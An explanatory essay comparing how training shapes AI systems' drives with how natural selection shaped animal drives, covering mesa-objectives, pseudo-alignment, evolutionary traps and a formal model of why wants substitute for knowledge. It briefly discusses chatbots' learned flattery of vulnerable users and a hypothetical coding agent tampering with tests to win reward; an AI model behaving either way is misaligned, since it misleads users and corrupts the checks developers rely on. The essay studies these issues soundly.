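# Do AI systems' drives fit their training environment as animals' drives fit the ancestral environment?

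## What is being compared, and what would it mean for drives to track an environment?

Animals eat, mate, keep warm and guard their young, and biologists explain most of these tendencies by how they helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents also have lasting tendencies, such as flattering users, pressing on with half-finished tasks and refusing certain requests. Most of these came from training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts a system according to how well it scores, rather than from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Because natural selection and training both keep what does well by some measure, many writers on AI reason from animals to machines, but they reach different conclusions. Some expect AI systems to want what their developers trained them for, some expect them to want only things that accompanied it in training,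 and some expect them to want nothing of their own.

A drive is a lasting disposition to bring about or avoid something. Observers infer it from behaviour across many situations. Neither "drive" nor "want", the everyday word for it, implies any feeling.

### Natural selection and the squirrel

Organisms reproduce, and their offspring inherit most of their traits. Occasionally a mutation, or copying error, changes a trait. Most mutations are harmful, but a few make their carriers slightly better at reproducing, and over generations those variants replace the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines this process as a difference in reproduction due to a difference in fitness among organisms that share an environment. Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, including the copies that relatives pass on (biologists say "inclusive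 fitness" when they want to stress the relatives). Because fitness describes how a design does on average, a squirrel killed by lightning in its first summer had the same fitness as its twin that survived.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors with some recurring problem. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides write that evolution also results in by-products, which came along because they were tied to something useful, and random effects. For example, the oxygen that plants give off is a by-product of the photosynthesis that feeds them.

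In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) sketch how squirrels could have evolved a drive to hoard nuts. Winter killed many of the squirrels' ancestors before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and in time the urge became strong and standard. A squirrel now hoards because it wants to hoard. It knows nothing of this history and may not even know that a buried nut means food in January.

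Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine another squirrel, one that wants only to pass on its genes and has worked out that burying nuts will help it survive to mate. Both squirrels bury nuts in October, but the second would presumably choose hiding places that are safer from thieves and easier to remember. Real squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of what they hide, according to the handful of studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. This figure proves little by itself, since hoarding can help a squirrel survive even if it loses most of the nuts. But it suggests looking at where squirrels hide nuts and how many they recover to distinguish two wants that both lead to burying nuts on an ordinary day.

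### How training works

A modern language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the network works through examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It expresses the error as a single number, the loss, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that does. It then repeats this with the next batch of examples.

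In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly human writing, one small piece at a time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that can continue almost any document. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or an agent, largely through reinforcement learning. The system acts, for instance by answering a question or editing a program. A grader scores the result, and the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that produced high-scoring actions. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks whether the code runs.

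The score is called the reward, which misleads people because a language model is not given the reward as a dog is given a biscuit. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, and the model need not receive it or care about it.

Natural selection and training correspond roughly as follows.

| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
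| Selection criterion | Fitness | Loss (error in predicting text) | Reward |
| What varies | Genes, by mutation and recombination | Parameters, by small calculated changes | The actions a system tries, and with them its parameters |
| What stays | Gene variants that left more copies | Changes that lower the loss | Changes that make high-scoring actions likelier |
| Environment | Past conditions that affected the trait | The body of text | Tasks, tools and graders |
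| Resulting drives | Hoarding nuts, staying warm | In dispute | In dispute |

The comparison is only rough. For example, mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, while gradient descent calculates which change would help. It is unclear how much of the comparison holds given such differences.

### Which environment?

A drive can only fit a particular environment. In *Attachment* (1969), the British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that anyone who calls something "adapted" has to specify a structure, an outcome, and an environment in which the structure attains that outcome. His example is a small car that suits London streets. This doesn't show whether the car also suits Alpine roads or the Sahara, and Bowlby thought it wise to assume that it suits only London until someone shows otherwise. The outcome can change too, since mechanics could rebuild the same car to power an electric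 generator.

Bowlby called the environment that a machine's makers had in mind its environment of *designed* adaptedness. He called the environment in which a living thing's ancestors had lived its environment of *evolutionary* adaptedness. A neural network doesn't fit neatly into either category. People built it and chose its tasks, but what happened to work during training shaped its inner structure, without an engineer's explicit assumptions about each part. In that respect, its training environment resembles the evolutionary kind. The hospital or law office where the developers expect to sell the system is a different environment, and it influenced the system's structure only if the training tasks resembled it.

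Evolutionary psychologists kept Bowlby's term but defined it more precisely. Tooby and Cosmides measure adaptedness by the spread of the genes behind a trait, whereas Bowlby had used the survival of the population. They define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the past conditions that bore on a given trait, "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". Each condition is weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness, so a winter that comes one year in fifty and kills nine squirrels in ten may count for more than many mild ones. Each adaptation has its own composite, so the eye and the language faculty have different ancestral environments. Critics had complained that the concept treats the past as uniform. Tooby and Cosmides answered that a composite can describe as much variation as there was, including how the risk from a predator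 changes with the moon.

It helps to describe an AI system's training environment with the same care. That environment consists of all the texts, tasks, tools and graders the system encounters while its parameters are changing, each weighted by how often it comes up and how strongly it changes the parameters. "Trained to write code" is therefore about as crude a description as "from the savannah". If a grader accepts any program that passes five tests, that leniency is as much a part of the environment as the programming problems are.

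On this account, a drive's fit is judged against the past environment that shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides hold that present conditions do not help explain an organism's present design, because the selection that built the design ended before those conditions arose. A squirrel in a park where people put out food all winter will still bury nuts. If the habit no longer helps it reproduce there, this is a mismatch, meaning that a drive that served fitness in the old environment fails to do so in the new one. The definition does not settle how closely animals' drives fit their past environments, which is a question for biological evidence.

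### Executing adaptations

A later essay by Tooby and Cosmides (1992), *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, makes the point by describing individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", a distinction that writers on AI have repeated ever since. Selection built an animal's mechanisms over many generations. Those mechanisms, together with whatever the animal encounters, produce its behaviour, and selection does not adjust that behaviour to the situation as the animal acts. The essay gives the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. To explain why she does this, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene. It is a mistake to ask how Susan is raising her fitness by salting her eggs.

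Some of the mechanisms do pursue goals, but narrow ones like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Tooby and Cosmides went further and said that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, since they allow that their gene-minded squirrel could exist in principle. The statement about adaptation-executers requires only that evolution did not build such a squirrel, not that building one is impossible.

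Tooby and Cosmides were disagreeing with researchers who described organisms as striving for fitness and looked for ways in which present behaviour raises present fitness. They thought these researchers were confusing a process with its product. Evolution tends to raise fitness, so people slip into thinking that organisms are trying to raise it. Tooby and Cosmides did not object to such talk as a rule of thumb for building models, as long as nobody took it literally.

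The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the statement in a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His example is taste buds, which steered people towards sugar and fat when both were scarce and now steer them towards ice cream. He compares them with a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose was in the designer's head, and a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. He argues that people like sweetness and act on that liking wherever they are. They do not work out what would spread their genes today, or what would have spread them in a hunter-gatherer band, which had no chocolate.

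The 2007 essay is about organisms and tools, but Yudkowsky and Soares apply its reasoning to gradient descent, which they think tends to settle on whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They give chatbots as an example. Training often reinforced answers that flattered the user, and the chatbots seem to have ended up with something like a basic impulse to flatter, which operates even when the user is at risk of psychosis. This reading is plausible, though we can't tell from flattery alone whether it comes from an impulse or from a calculated bid for approval.

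### Base objective and mesa-objective

AI researchers have terms for the gap between what a process selects for and what its product pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings, and its criterion, the loss or the reward, is called the *base objective*. A trained network may sometimes run a search itself, for example through possible plans. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion of its search the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in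 training.

They illustrate the gap with a thought experiment. An agent learns to cross mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives describe what it might have learned:

- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

If all the doors in the training mazes are red and nothing else is, these functions agree in every training maze, so scores from those mazes can't distinguish them. The functions disagree in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects. An agent that heads for the red objects there is *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective matched the base objective only in the training mazes. An agent is *robustly aligned* if its objective keeps matching the base objective in new environments.

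Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration. Selection had fitness as its base objective but produced human brains that pursue other things, so some people decide against having children. The researchers call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. That modesty seems right. One example shows that a process which selects on one criterion can produce an optimiser with a different one, but not how often this happens or whether gradient descent does the same.

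The squirrel does not fit this vocabulary neatly. Hubinger and colleagues think most organisms carry out rules of thumb left by selection rather than searching for anything. If a squirrel burying a nut is doing that, it has no mesa-objective, though it clearly has a drive to hoard. "Drive" is closer to what they call the behavioural objective, the objective an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Taken strictly, even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so calling something a drive is not very informative unless it shows up across varied situations.

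### Wanting the reward, the intention, the proxy or the task

"AI systems want what their developers trained them for" can mean several things. For example, developers who want reliable software might train a coding agent to fix bugs, with a grader that scores each fix by running tests. If the agent wants the reward, it will do whatever it believes the grader scores highly, including tampering with the tests if it expects that to work. If it wants what the designers intended, it will repair faults that the tests miss and report tests that are wrong. It might instead want a proxy, something that accompanied high scores in training but may not elsewhere, such as seeing every test pass. Or it might want the task itself and look for bugs in code that nobody asked it to touch. All of these agents fix the bug when the tests are good and the request is clear.

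Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, divides the possibilities more finely for an imagined future system. He separates what developers intend from the written specification they train with, for example, because a document can have consequences its writers did not intend. He and two colleagues, who had all worked on the same scenario, also estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent in the system, allowing for several at once. They gave 15, 30 and 40 per cent for goals that match the developers' intentions, and 50, 80 and 50 per cent for proxies, a category that included generally useful aims such as gaining resources. They disagreed most about reward, giving 50, 5 and 20 per cent.

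*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) helps explain such disagreement. It observes that the rival hypotheses share a justification, because an AI system with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Success in training is therefore evidence for all of them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that which motives a system has still matters a great deal, since near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when the system reflects on them.

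### Three claims that can come apart

Arguments about whether drives fit an environment tend to conflate three claims. The *fit claim* is that a system's drives are those that led to success in its environment of selection. The *aim claim* is that the drives are directed at the selection criterion or at what the designers intended. The *completeness claim* is that the system has no drives except those selected by training or, for an animal, by natural selection.

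The squirrel's hoarding supports the fit claim but is evidence against the aim claim. An AI model could show the reverse. Suppose developers want honest progress reports, but their grader gives higher scores to confident ones. A model that had picked up a liking for honesty from human writing, and somehow kept it through training, would want what its developers intended even though that preference had lowered its reward.

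The completeness claim can be true even when the claims about fit and aim are false. If a grader favoured long answers for a few weeks and then short ones for many months, a leftover drive towards length would be entirely a product of selection. But that drive would not have increased reward over the whole of training, and nobody ever wanted length for its own sake. The completeness claim is also trivially true of a system with no drives, which is one way to understand the view that AI systems want nothing of their own.

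Fit can also hold without completeness. Suppose squirrels became curious as a side effect of evolving larger brains to remember where nuts were, and their curiosity helped them find food, but too little for selection to act on. All their drives would then fit the ancestral environment, even though curiosity was never selected for. The origin of language models' drives is an open question even among developers. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves undecided whether later training adds goals beyond those of the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining.

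Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Testing fit means comparing a drive with the record of what did well in the environment of selection. Testing aim requires situations in which the candidate targets separate, like the maze with blue doors. Testing completeness requires an inventory of everything a system wants, with a history for each item. Such an inventory calls for caution because in biology, as Tooby and Cosmides point out, by-products are usually recognisable only as what remains once someone has described the adaptations. An observer who ignores the adaptations can "discover" as many by-products as he likes.

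## How closely do animals' drives fit the environments that shaped them?

Biologists can't watch selection act on a squirrel's ancestors, so they have to test indirectly whether drives fit past environments. Much of the best evidence comes from related species that have lived differently for a long time. If drives fit past environments, a lasting change in diet or predators should eventually change what animals seek and flee, while relatives that kept the old way of life should keep the old drives.

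### Sweet taste in cats and hummingbirds

Most mammals that eat plants seek out sugar, but cats, which live on meat, are indifferent to it. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to a defective gene. Mammals detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. The cat's T1R3 gene was intact and active, but its T1R2 gene lacked 247 base pairs (the units of DNA). Cells read base pairs in groups of three, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the gap changes how the rest of the gene is read and soon produces a false stop signal. Tests with more than 70 primers (short pieces of DNA that bind to a matching sequence) found no sign that cat taste buds use the gene. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same gap. Dogs, which like sugar, have an intact T1R2 gene.

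This looks like a close fit between drive and diet, but Li and colleagues could not tell which changed first. If the cats' ancestors gave up plants first, sweet taste became useless and selection stopped removing damaged copies of the gene. If the gene broke first, the loss may have pushed those ancestors towards meat, so that the diet came to fit the taste. *A Matter of Taste*, a survey of lost taste genes, reports that several lineages of strict meat-eaters lost the sweet receptor independently, but that the ferret and the Canadian otter still have an intact gene despite their carnivorous diet.

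Hummingbirds, by contrast, gained the ability to taste sugar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) found no T1R2 gene in the genomes of ten bird species. Alligators have the gene, so an ancestor of the birds probably lost it. But hummingbirds feed on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. To find out how they taste sugar, the team put receptors from several birds into cultured cells and measured which substances activated them. In most vertebrates, a receptor that combines T1R3 with a third protein, T1R1, detects the savoury taste of amino acids. The chicken and swift versions responded to amino acids but not to sugar at any concentration tested, while the hummingbird version responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose.

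The researchers then swapped pieces between the chicken's T1R3 and the hummingbird's. Changing 19 amino acids in the chicken protein was enough to make it respond to sucrose when paired with the hummingbird's T1R1. Swifts, the closest living relatives of hummingbirds, eat insects, so the new sense appeared in the lineage that began feeding on nectar. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* narrows the date by reconstructing ancestral receptors. The common ancestor of all hummingbirds, which lived at least 22 million years ago, could already taste sugar, but the older ancestor they share with swifts could not.

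I think the hummingbird is stronger evidence than the cat that animals' drives fit their environments, because a single accident can break a gene, but accident alone is unlikely to produce many changes that together create a working sugar detector.

Baldwin and colleagues also tested which liquids the birds prefer. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds stopped drinking plain water after three or four licks, about a quarter of a second, which is too soon for digestion to have influenced them. They drank erythritol, a sweetener that activates the hummingbird's receptor but supplies no usable energy, as readily as sucrose. Wild Anna's hummingbirds in the Santa Monica Mountains also liked erythritol. Neither species liked aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the birds' receptor. The captive tests used only three or four birds each, but the wild birds made similar choices.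 A drive towards sweetness fits an environment in which sweet liquid is nectar, though the birds' fondness for erythritol suggests that the drive is for the taste rather than the energy.

### Fear on islands

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk up to them. He supposed that where predators were scarce, selection no longer maintained the habit of running away, which takes time and energy. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested the pattern with published data on 66 lizard species, 25 of them from islands. They compared flight initiation distance, which is how close a researcher gets before the lizard flees. They used only studies in which the researcher approached at a steady speed between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second.

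Cooper and colleagues found that the farther a lizard population lived from the mainland, the closer it let people come before fleeing, after allowing for body size and approach speed. Lizards fled sooner if they were bigger or if someone approached them faster. Among the island species, distance from the mainland, body length and approach speed together accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. Statistical models that ignored the lizards' family tree fitted the data better than models that included it, so a species' wariness seems to depend more on where it lives than on its ancestry.

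The study used distance from the mainland as a proxy for predators, which it did not count, because mammals that hunt lizards seldom reach remote islands. Cooper and colleagues also concede that individual lizards might learn to be tame, although they expect that genes have changed too. *What Need for Speed?* found that lizards from islands missing predators also sprint more slowly, which is harder to attribute to learning. The pattern does not always hold. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that has become more defensive.

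Fear also adjusts to change at very different speeds. Cooper and colleagues cite a lizard population that grew tamer within 30 years of its introduction to an island with less predation, and deer that still respond to one kind of cat thousands of years after it disappeared. One explanation they mention is that animals keep their defences against an absent predator as long as another predator remains.

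Tameness does an animal little harm until a predator arrives. Lilford's wall lizard, a native of Menorca, died out on the main island after people introduced predators. *From tameness to wariness* reports that the surviving populations react no differently to the scent of a snake than to no scent. They may have lost the ability to recognise snakes or never had it.

### How a cue separates from its benefit

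Animals rely on cues they can perceive, such as brightness, colour or sweetness, because they cannot perceive fitness itself. Selection favoured animals that followed cues which regularly accompanied something useful among their ancestors. It could not favour animals for telling those cues from imitations that did not exist yet. When the surroundings change, usually because of people, a new object may give off the old cue without the old benefit, or the cue may now accompany a danger, and the animal follows it anyway. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an evolutionary trap.

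The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that following a cue brings a benefit *b* with probability *p* and otherwise brings a cost *c*. On average, following it pays when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If following a cue helps an animal as much when the cue is right as it harms the animal when the cue is wrong, the drive to follow it is beneficial on average as long as the cue is right more than half the time. A new hotel on the beach can make the cue less reliable in a single season, but the drive stays as strong as before. The population recovers if it learns or evolves quickly enough, but it may die out if it shrinks too far first.

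Newly hatched sea turtles usually emerge at night and have to reach the water before they dry out or something eats them. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes an innate tendency to head for the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach lies over the sea. Hatchlings also turn away from dark shapes such as dunes. But they will follow light that doesn't come from the direction of the sea. In 1958, according to the Sea Turtle Conservancy, the biologist John Hendrickson reported that he could guide hatchlings "at will" with a flashlight.

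Street lamps and hotels accidentally draw turtle hatchlings away from the sea. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged on a stretch of the Florida coast between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36 per cent), there was a disorientation event, meaning that the tracks of at least five hatchlings led the wrong way. An average of 54 per cent of the hatchlings in those nests went astray. About 39 per cent of the stray hatchlings eventually reached the water, while 6 per cent reached roads and car parks. Hatchlings lost their way more often on nights with less moonlight, as one would expect if lamps stand out more against a dark sky. The county is heavily lit and has few natural dunes, so these figures don't describe turtles in general. Even there, most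 nests had no disorientation event, so the hatchlings' inherited drive towards light still often leads them to the sea.

Male giant jewel beetles in Australia look for females that are large, brown and bumpy, and they also try to mate with "stubbies", short beer bottles with the same features that people threw away along the roads. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who described the behaviour in 1983, put four stubbies on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) reports that two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One held on while ants bit its genitals. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled finding pieces of many beetles around the more attractive bottles.

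The experiment was small, with six males and four bottles, but the result is hard to explain unless the males mistook the bottles for females. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, write that the males went back to females after the manufacturer removed the bumps from the bottles. This suggests that the bumps were the cue, though Rentz suspected the brown colour more. Solar panels provide a clearer demonstration. They polarise light as water does, and so attract insects that lay their eggs in ponds. Robertson and Blumstein report that a grid of white lines on the panels ends the attraction.

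To prove that something is a trap, researchers have to show that animals like the worse option at least as much as the better one, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that met both conditions for species whose conservation status was known. Those papers covered 100 species, including birds, mammals, reptiles and insects. This is good evidence that traps occur in very different kinds of animals, but we can't use it to estimate how often drives lead animals to the worse option, because biologists tend to study animals that are in trouble.

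Few of these studies recorded what the animals preferred before the change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, criticize this omission and address it with a laboratory experiment. They founded twelve populations of spider mites, a common greenhouse pest, from a stock living on tomato plants. In each generation they put 100 females from each population between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, and recorded a day later where the mites had settled. In four populations only the mites that chose tomato got to breed, in four only those that chose cucumber, and in the other four the required choice alternated. All twelve populations raised their young on tomato.

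Mortier and Bonte expected the preferences to diverge, but after ten generations the mites still preferred cucumber, even in the populations bred from tomato-choosers. Yet they now reproduced better on tomato, so a harmless preference had become a harmful one. Ten generations is a short time, and a longer experiment might have changed the preference. Still, the result shows that a drive can persist for a while even under direct selection, while the animal's other traits adapt.

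### The human sweet tooth

Writers on AI cite the human taste for sweet food more often than any of these cases, as Yudkowsky did with ice cream. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations in psychiatry, gives much the same account and links the craving to an obesity epidemic. Biologists generally use the term "trap" for other animals and "mismatch" for humans, but *Evolution of the polycrisis* treats overeating sugar as a trap too.

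The claim that the craving suited an older diet is well supported. Cats and hummingbirds give independent evidence that sweet taste tends to go with diet, so the claim doesn't depend on speculation about the Pleistocene. The claim that the craving now lowers fitness is weaker. A hatchling that crawls into a car park dies before it can breed, but much of the harm from sugar comes in middle age or later, when many people have already had their children. A sweet tooth may therefore damage health much more than it lowers fitness. Diets have also changed in many ways at once, along with work, medicine and contraception, which makes sugar's effect on fitness hard to isolate. Sweet taste is a clear example of a drive that pursues a proxy, but a less clear example of a trap by the two-part test above.

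### Was there an ancestral environment to fit?

The cue a drive relies on can stay reliable even when the habitat varies enormously. Human ancestors lived in forests, on grasslands and by the sea, through warm periods and ice ages, so there was no single ancestral environment. Tooby and Cosmides allow for this by treating the ancestral environment as a composite, defined separately for each trait. Loggerheads, for example, have nested through many climates, but their drive to find the sea depends on only a few regularities, mainly that the horizon over the water was brighter than the dunes.

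To test whether a drive fits past conditions, researchers need evidence, independent of the drive itself, about which conditions mattered to it. If they infer that jealousy was once advantageous only because people are jealous, nothing could show that jealousy doesn't fit the environment that shaped it. The lizard study avoids this circularity because anyone can measure an island's distance from the mainland without knowing how timid its lizards are. Many claims about human psychology have no comparable independent measure, so they deserve less confidence.

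A second complaint is that some popular accounts treat evolution as having stopped in the Stone Age. Most mammals largely stop making lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, after weaning. Yet many human adults can digest milk because of mutations that spread within roughly the last ten thousand years, after their ancestors began to keep cattle, goats or camels. This example refutes the popular accounts but not the composite, which can include recent conditions as long as they affected selection. It shows that a useful gene can spread in a few thousand years, but because it concerns digestion, it doesn't show that a drive can change as fast. The newly tame lizards are better evidence of that, as are domestic animals, whose drives breeders have deliberately altered.

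Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown raised a different problem in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006). Organisms change their environments. Beavers dam streams, and people heat their houses, so a primate that evolved in the tropics can live in Norway without being cold for long. If people rebuild their surroundings to suit themselves, their drives should fit modern life better than the idea of a Stone Age mind suggests. That seems right about warmth. But people build to satisfy their drives, which only sometimes serves fitness. An ice-cream parlour, for example, is designed to suit human tastes, whether or not eating there serves fitness. What one species builds can also ruin the fit between another species' drives and its environment, as happened with the hatchlings in Pinellas County.

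The last objection is that selection did not shape every trait. Some traits are by-products, and others spread by drift, in which a gene variant becomes common through luck, as when a storm happens to kill most of the animals that lack it. Drift is strongest in small populations, and island populations are often small, so it could easily make one island's lizards tame. But it doesn't explain the trend across many species well, because chance should make some remote populations tamer and others more nervous.

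*Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* argues that when vertebrates lose taste receptors, the loss is not an adaptation. A change of diet makes the receptor useless, so selection stops removing damaged copies of its gene. At some point a mutation disables the gene, and the disabled copy then has to spread through the whole species. On this view, selection stopped acting against cats that were indifferent to sugar but never favoured them. This also helps explain why ferrets and otters still have a working copy, since a gene that is no longer needed keeps working until a mutation disables it (though they may also have some use for it that nobody has identified).

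### Qualified fit, and drives that selection did not choose

Animals' drives tend to fit conditions that recurred for many generations, made a real difference to survival or reproduction, and came with a cue that the animal could detect. The fit is looser where the conditions are recent or where a mistake does little harm. It also holds only on average, and it may not hold in new conditions, such as on a beach lit by lamps, where sea turtle hatchlings can crawl toward the lamps instead of the sea.

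The completeness claim is weaker. Hummingbirds like erythritol because it happens to activate a receptor that evolved to detect sugar, although their ancestors presumably gained nothing from liking it. A defender could fairly reply that this is the old drive for sweetness with a new object rather than an extra drive, so the claim depends heavily on how finely one divides drives.

Preferences that depend on experience are harder to explain by selection. Besides the persistent preference for cucumber, Mortier and Bonte found that the plant on which a mite grew up influenced which plant it chose, so two mites with the same genes can prefer different plants. Selection may well have favoured a tendency to return to familiar food, but it did not determine which food that was. Chance can also shape preferences. If the cats' gene broke before their diet changed, part of the modern cat's taste for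 meat began with a chance mutation.

Human stamp collecting is a clearer case. Some people spend decades and a lot of money on it, though it never helped anyone's ancestors leave more descendants. It presumably draws on abilities and interests that selection did favour, but the completeness claim is about the drives themselves, and it is false of stamp collectors and probably of mites.

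## Why does selection usually build wants for food and sex instead of a want for reproductive success?

Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because selection gave them a want for something large, brown and bumpy. A male that wanted offspring instead, and understood where they come from, would ignore the bottles and seems likely to outbreed its rivals. Economists and computer scientists have tried to explain formally why selection didn't produce such a beetle, and most of their explanations depend on what the animal doesn't know.

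### Wants as a substitute for knowledge

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people value anything besides successful descendants. They argue that if an agent fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, wanting as many descendants as possible would serve it strictly better than valuing food or sex for its own sake. Real animals lack this understanding, and selection can't easily provide it.

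Selection can adjust a taste without the animal knowing why the taste helps. If animals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, those with the most useful degree of liking leave more young, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. Building a brain that knows about vitamin A, what it does in the body and how that affects reproduction would take far more trial and error. Similarly, mutations can easily strengthen a sexual urge, but it is much harder for them to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and that the chance varies with age and health.

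A made-up example shows how much this ignorance can matter. Suppose that sweet food helps an animal 90 per cent of the time and harms it the other 10 per cent. A right decision to eat or refuse gains the animal 1 unit of fitness, and a wrong one loses it 1. One animal has a fixed want for sweetness and always eats. Another wants only fitness and judges each case, and it is right 70 per cent of the time for both good and bad food. Later the environment changes, and sweet food helps only 30 per cent of the time.

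| Average gain per decision | Sweet food helps in 90% of situations | Sweet food helps in 30% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed want for sweetness | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Own judgement | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

If judgement is right with probability *a*, it scores 2*a* − 1 on average. If sweet food helps with probability *p*, the fixed want scores 2*p* − 1. Judgement does better only when *a* is greater than *p*, which in the old environment means being right more than 90 per cent of the time. One could object that refusing food should score zero instead of gaining or losing a unit. Judgement would then score 0.6 in the old environment and 0 in the new one, but it would still need to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to beat the fixed want in the old one.

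The second animal does badly in the old environment because it doesn't know how often sweet food is good. If it knew the figure was 90 per cent, it would always eat, because even the food it judged harmful would be good about 79 per cent of the time. It would then earn 0.8, like the animal with the sweet tooth. So a taste for sweetness can substitute for knowledge the animal lacks, but the taste has the disadvantage of staying the same when the facts change.

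### The formal model

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent can't observe *p* or *q* directly, so it estimates each from a noisy signal, using the same rule for every signal. It gets 1 unit of utility (economists' measure of how much an agent wants something) from success, and *y* units from accepting, whatever happens afterwards.

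Let Δ be the true difference *p* − *q*, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent accepts when

δ + *y* > 0

but it would do best to accept whenever Δ > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* that maximises fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true difference in the cases where the agent is undecided. If accepting is better on average in those cases, a slightly stronger liking for the option would raise fitness, and if accepting is worse, a slightly weaker liking would. A pure want for success (*y* = 0) is therefore best only if the options are equally good, on average, when the agent estimates that they are.

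In one numerical example, rejecting an option always has a one-in-three chance of success, but the agent's signal of that chance is noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of success from accepting is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. The best value of *y*, the agent's liking for the option, is 1/3. This liking raises the agent's overall chance of success from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 55.6 per cent. The well-chosen want therefore recovers nearly half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

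The model also implies that the strength of a want needn't match the importance of its object. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate want for courtship, however much courtship matters to its fitness. By contrast, a want should be very strong when an action is usually right and the agent's own opinion about it is nearly worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking and coughing as examples. People can put off blinking for a few seconds, but they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should wait longer.

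They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt, but someone looking at a cooked steak knows little about whether famine will come next year. It would therefore be useful for beliefs to influence the decision to hunt more than the decision to eat. Selection could achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten, which would also explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. On this account, the conflict people feel about the cashews is part of a useful design.

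This explanation depends largely on the assumption that the agent applies one rule to all its signals. If selection could give it a correct rule for each kind of signal, the agent would need only the want for success. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that any real brain must be crude compared with the variety of situations it faces. That seems right, though their argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement.

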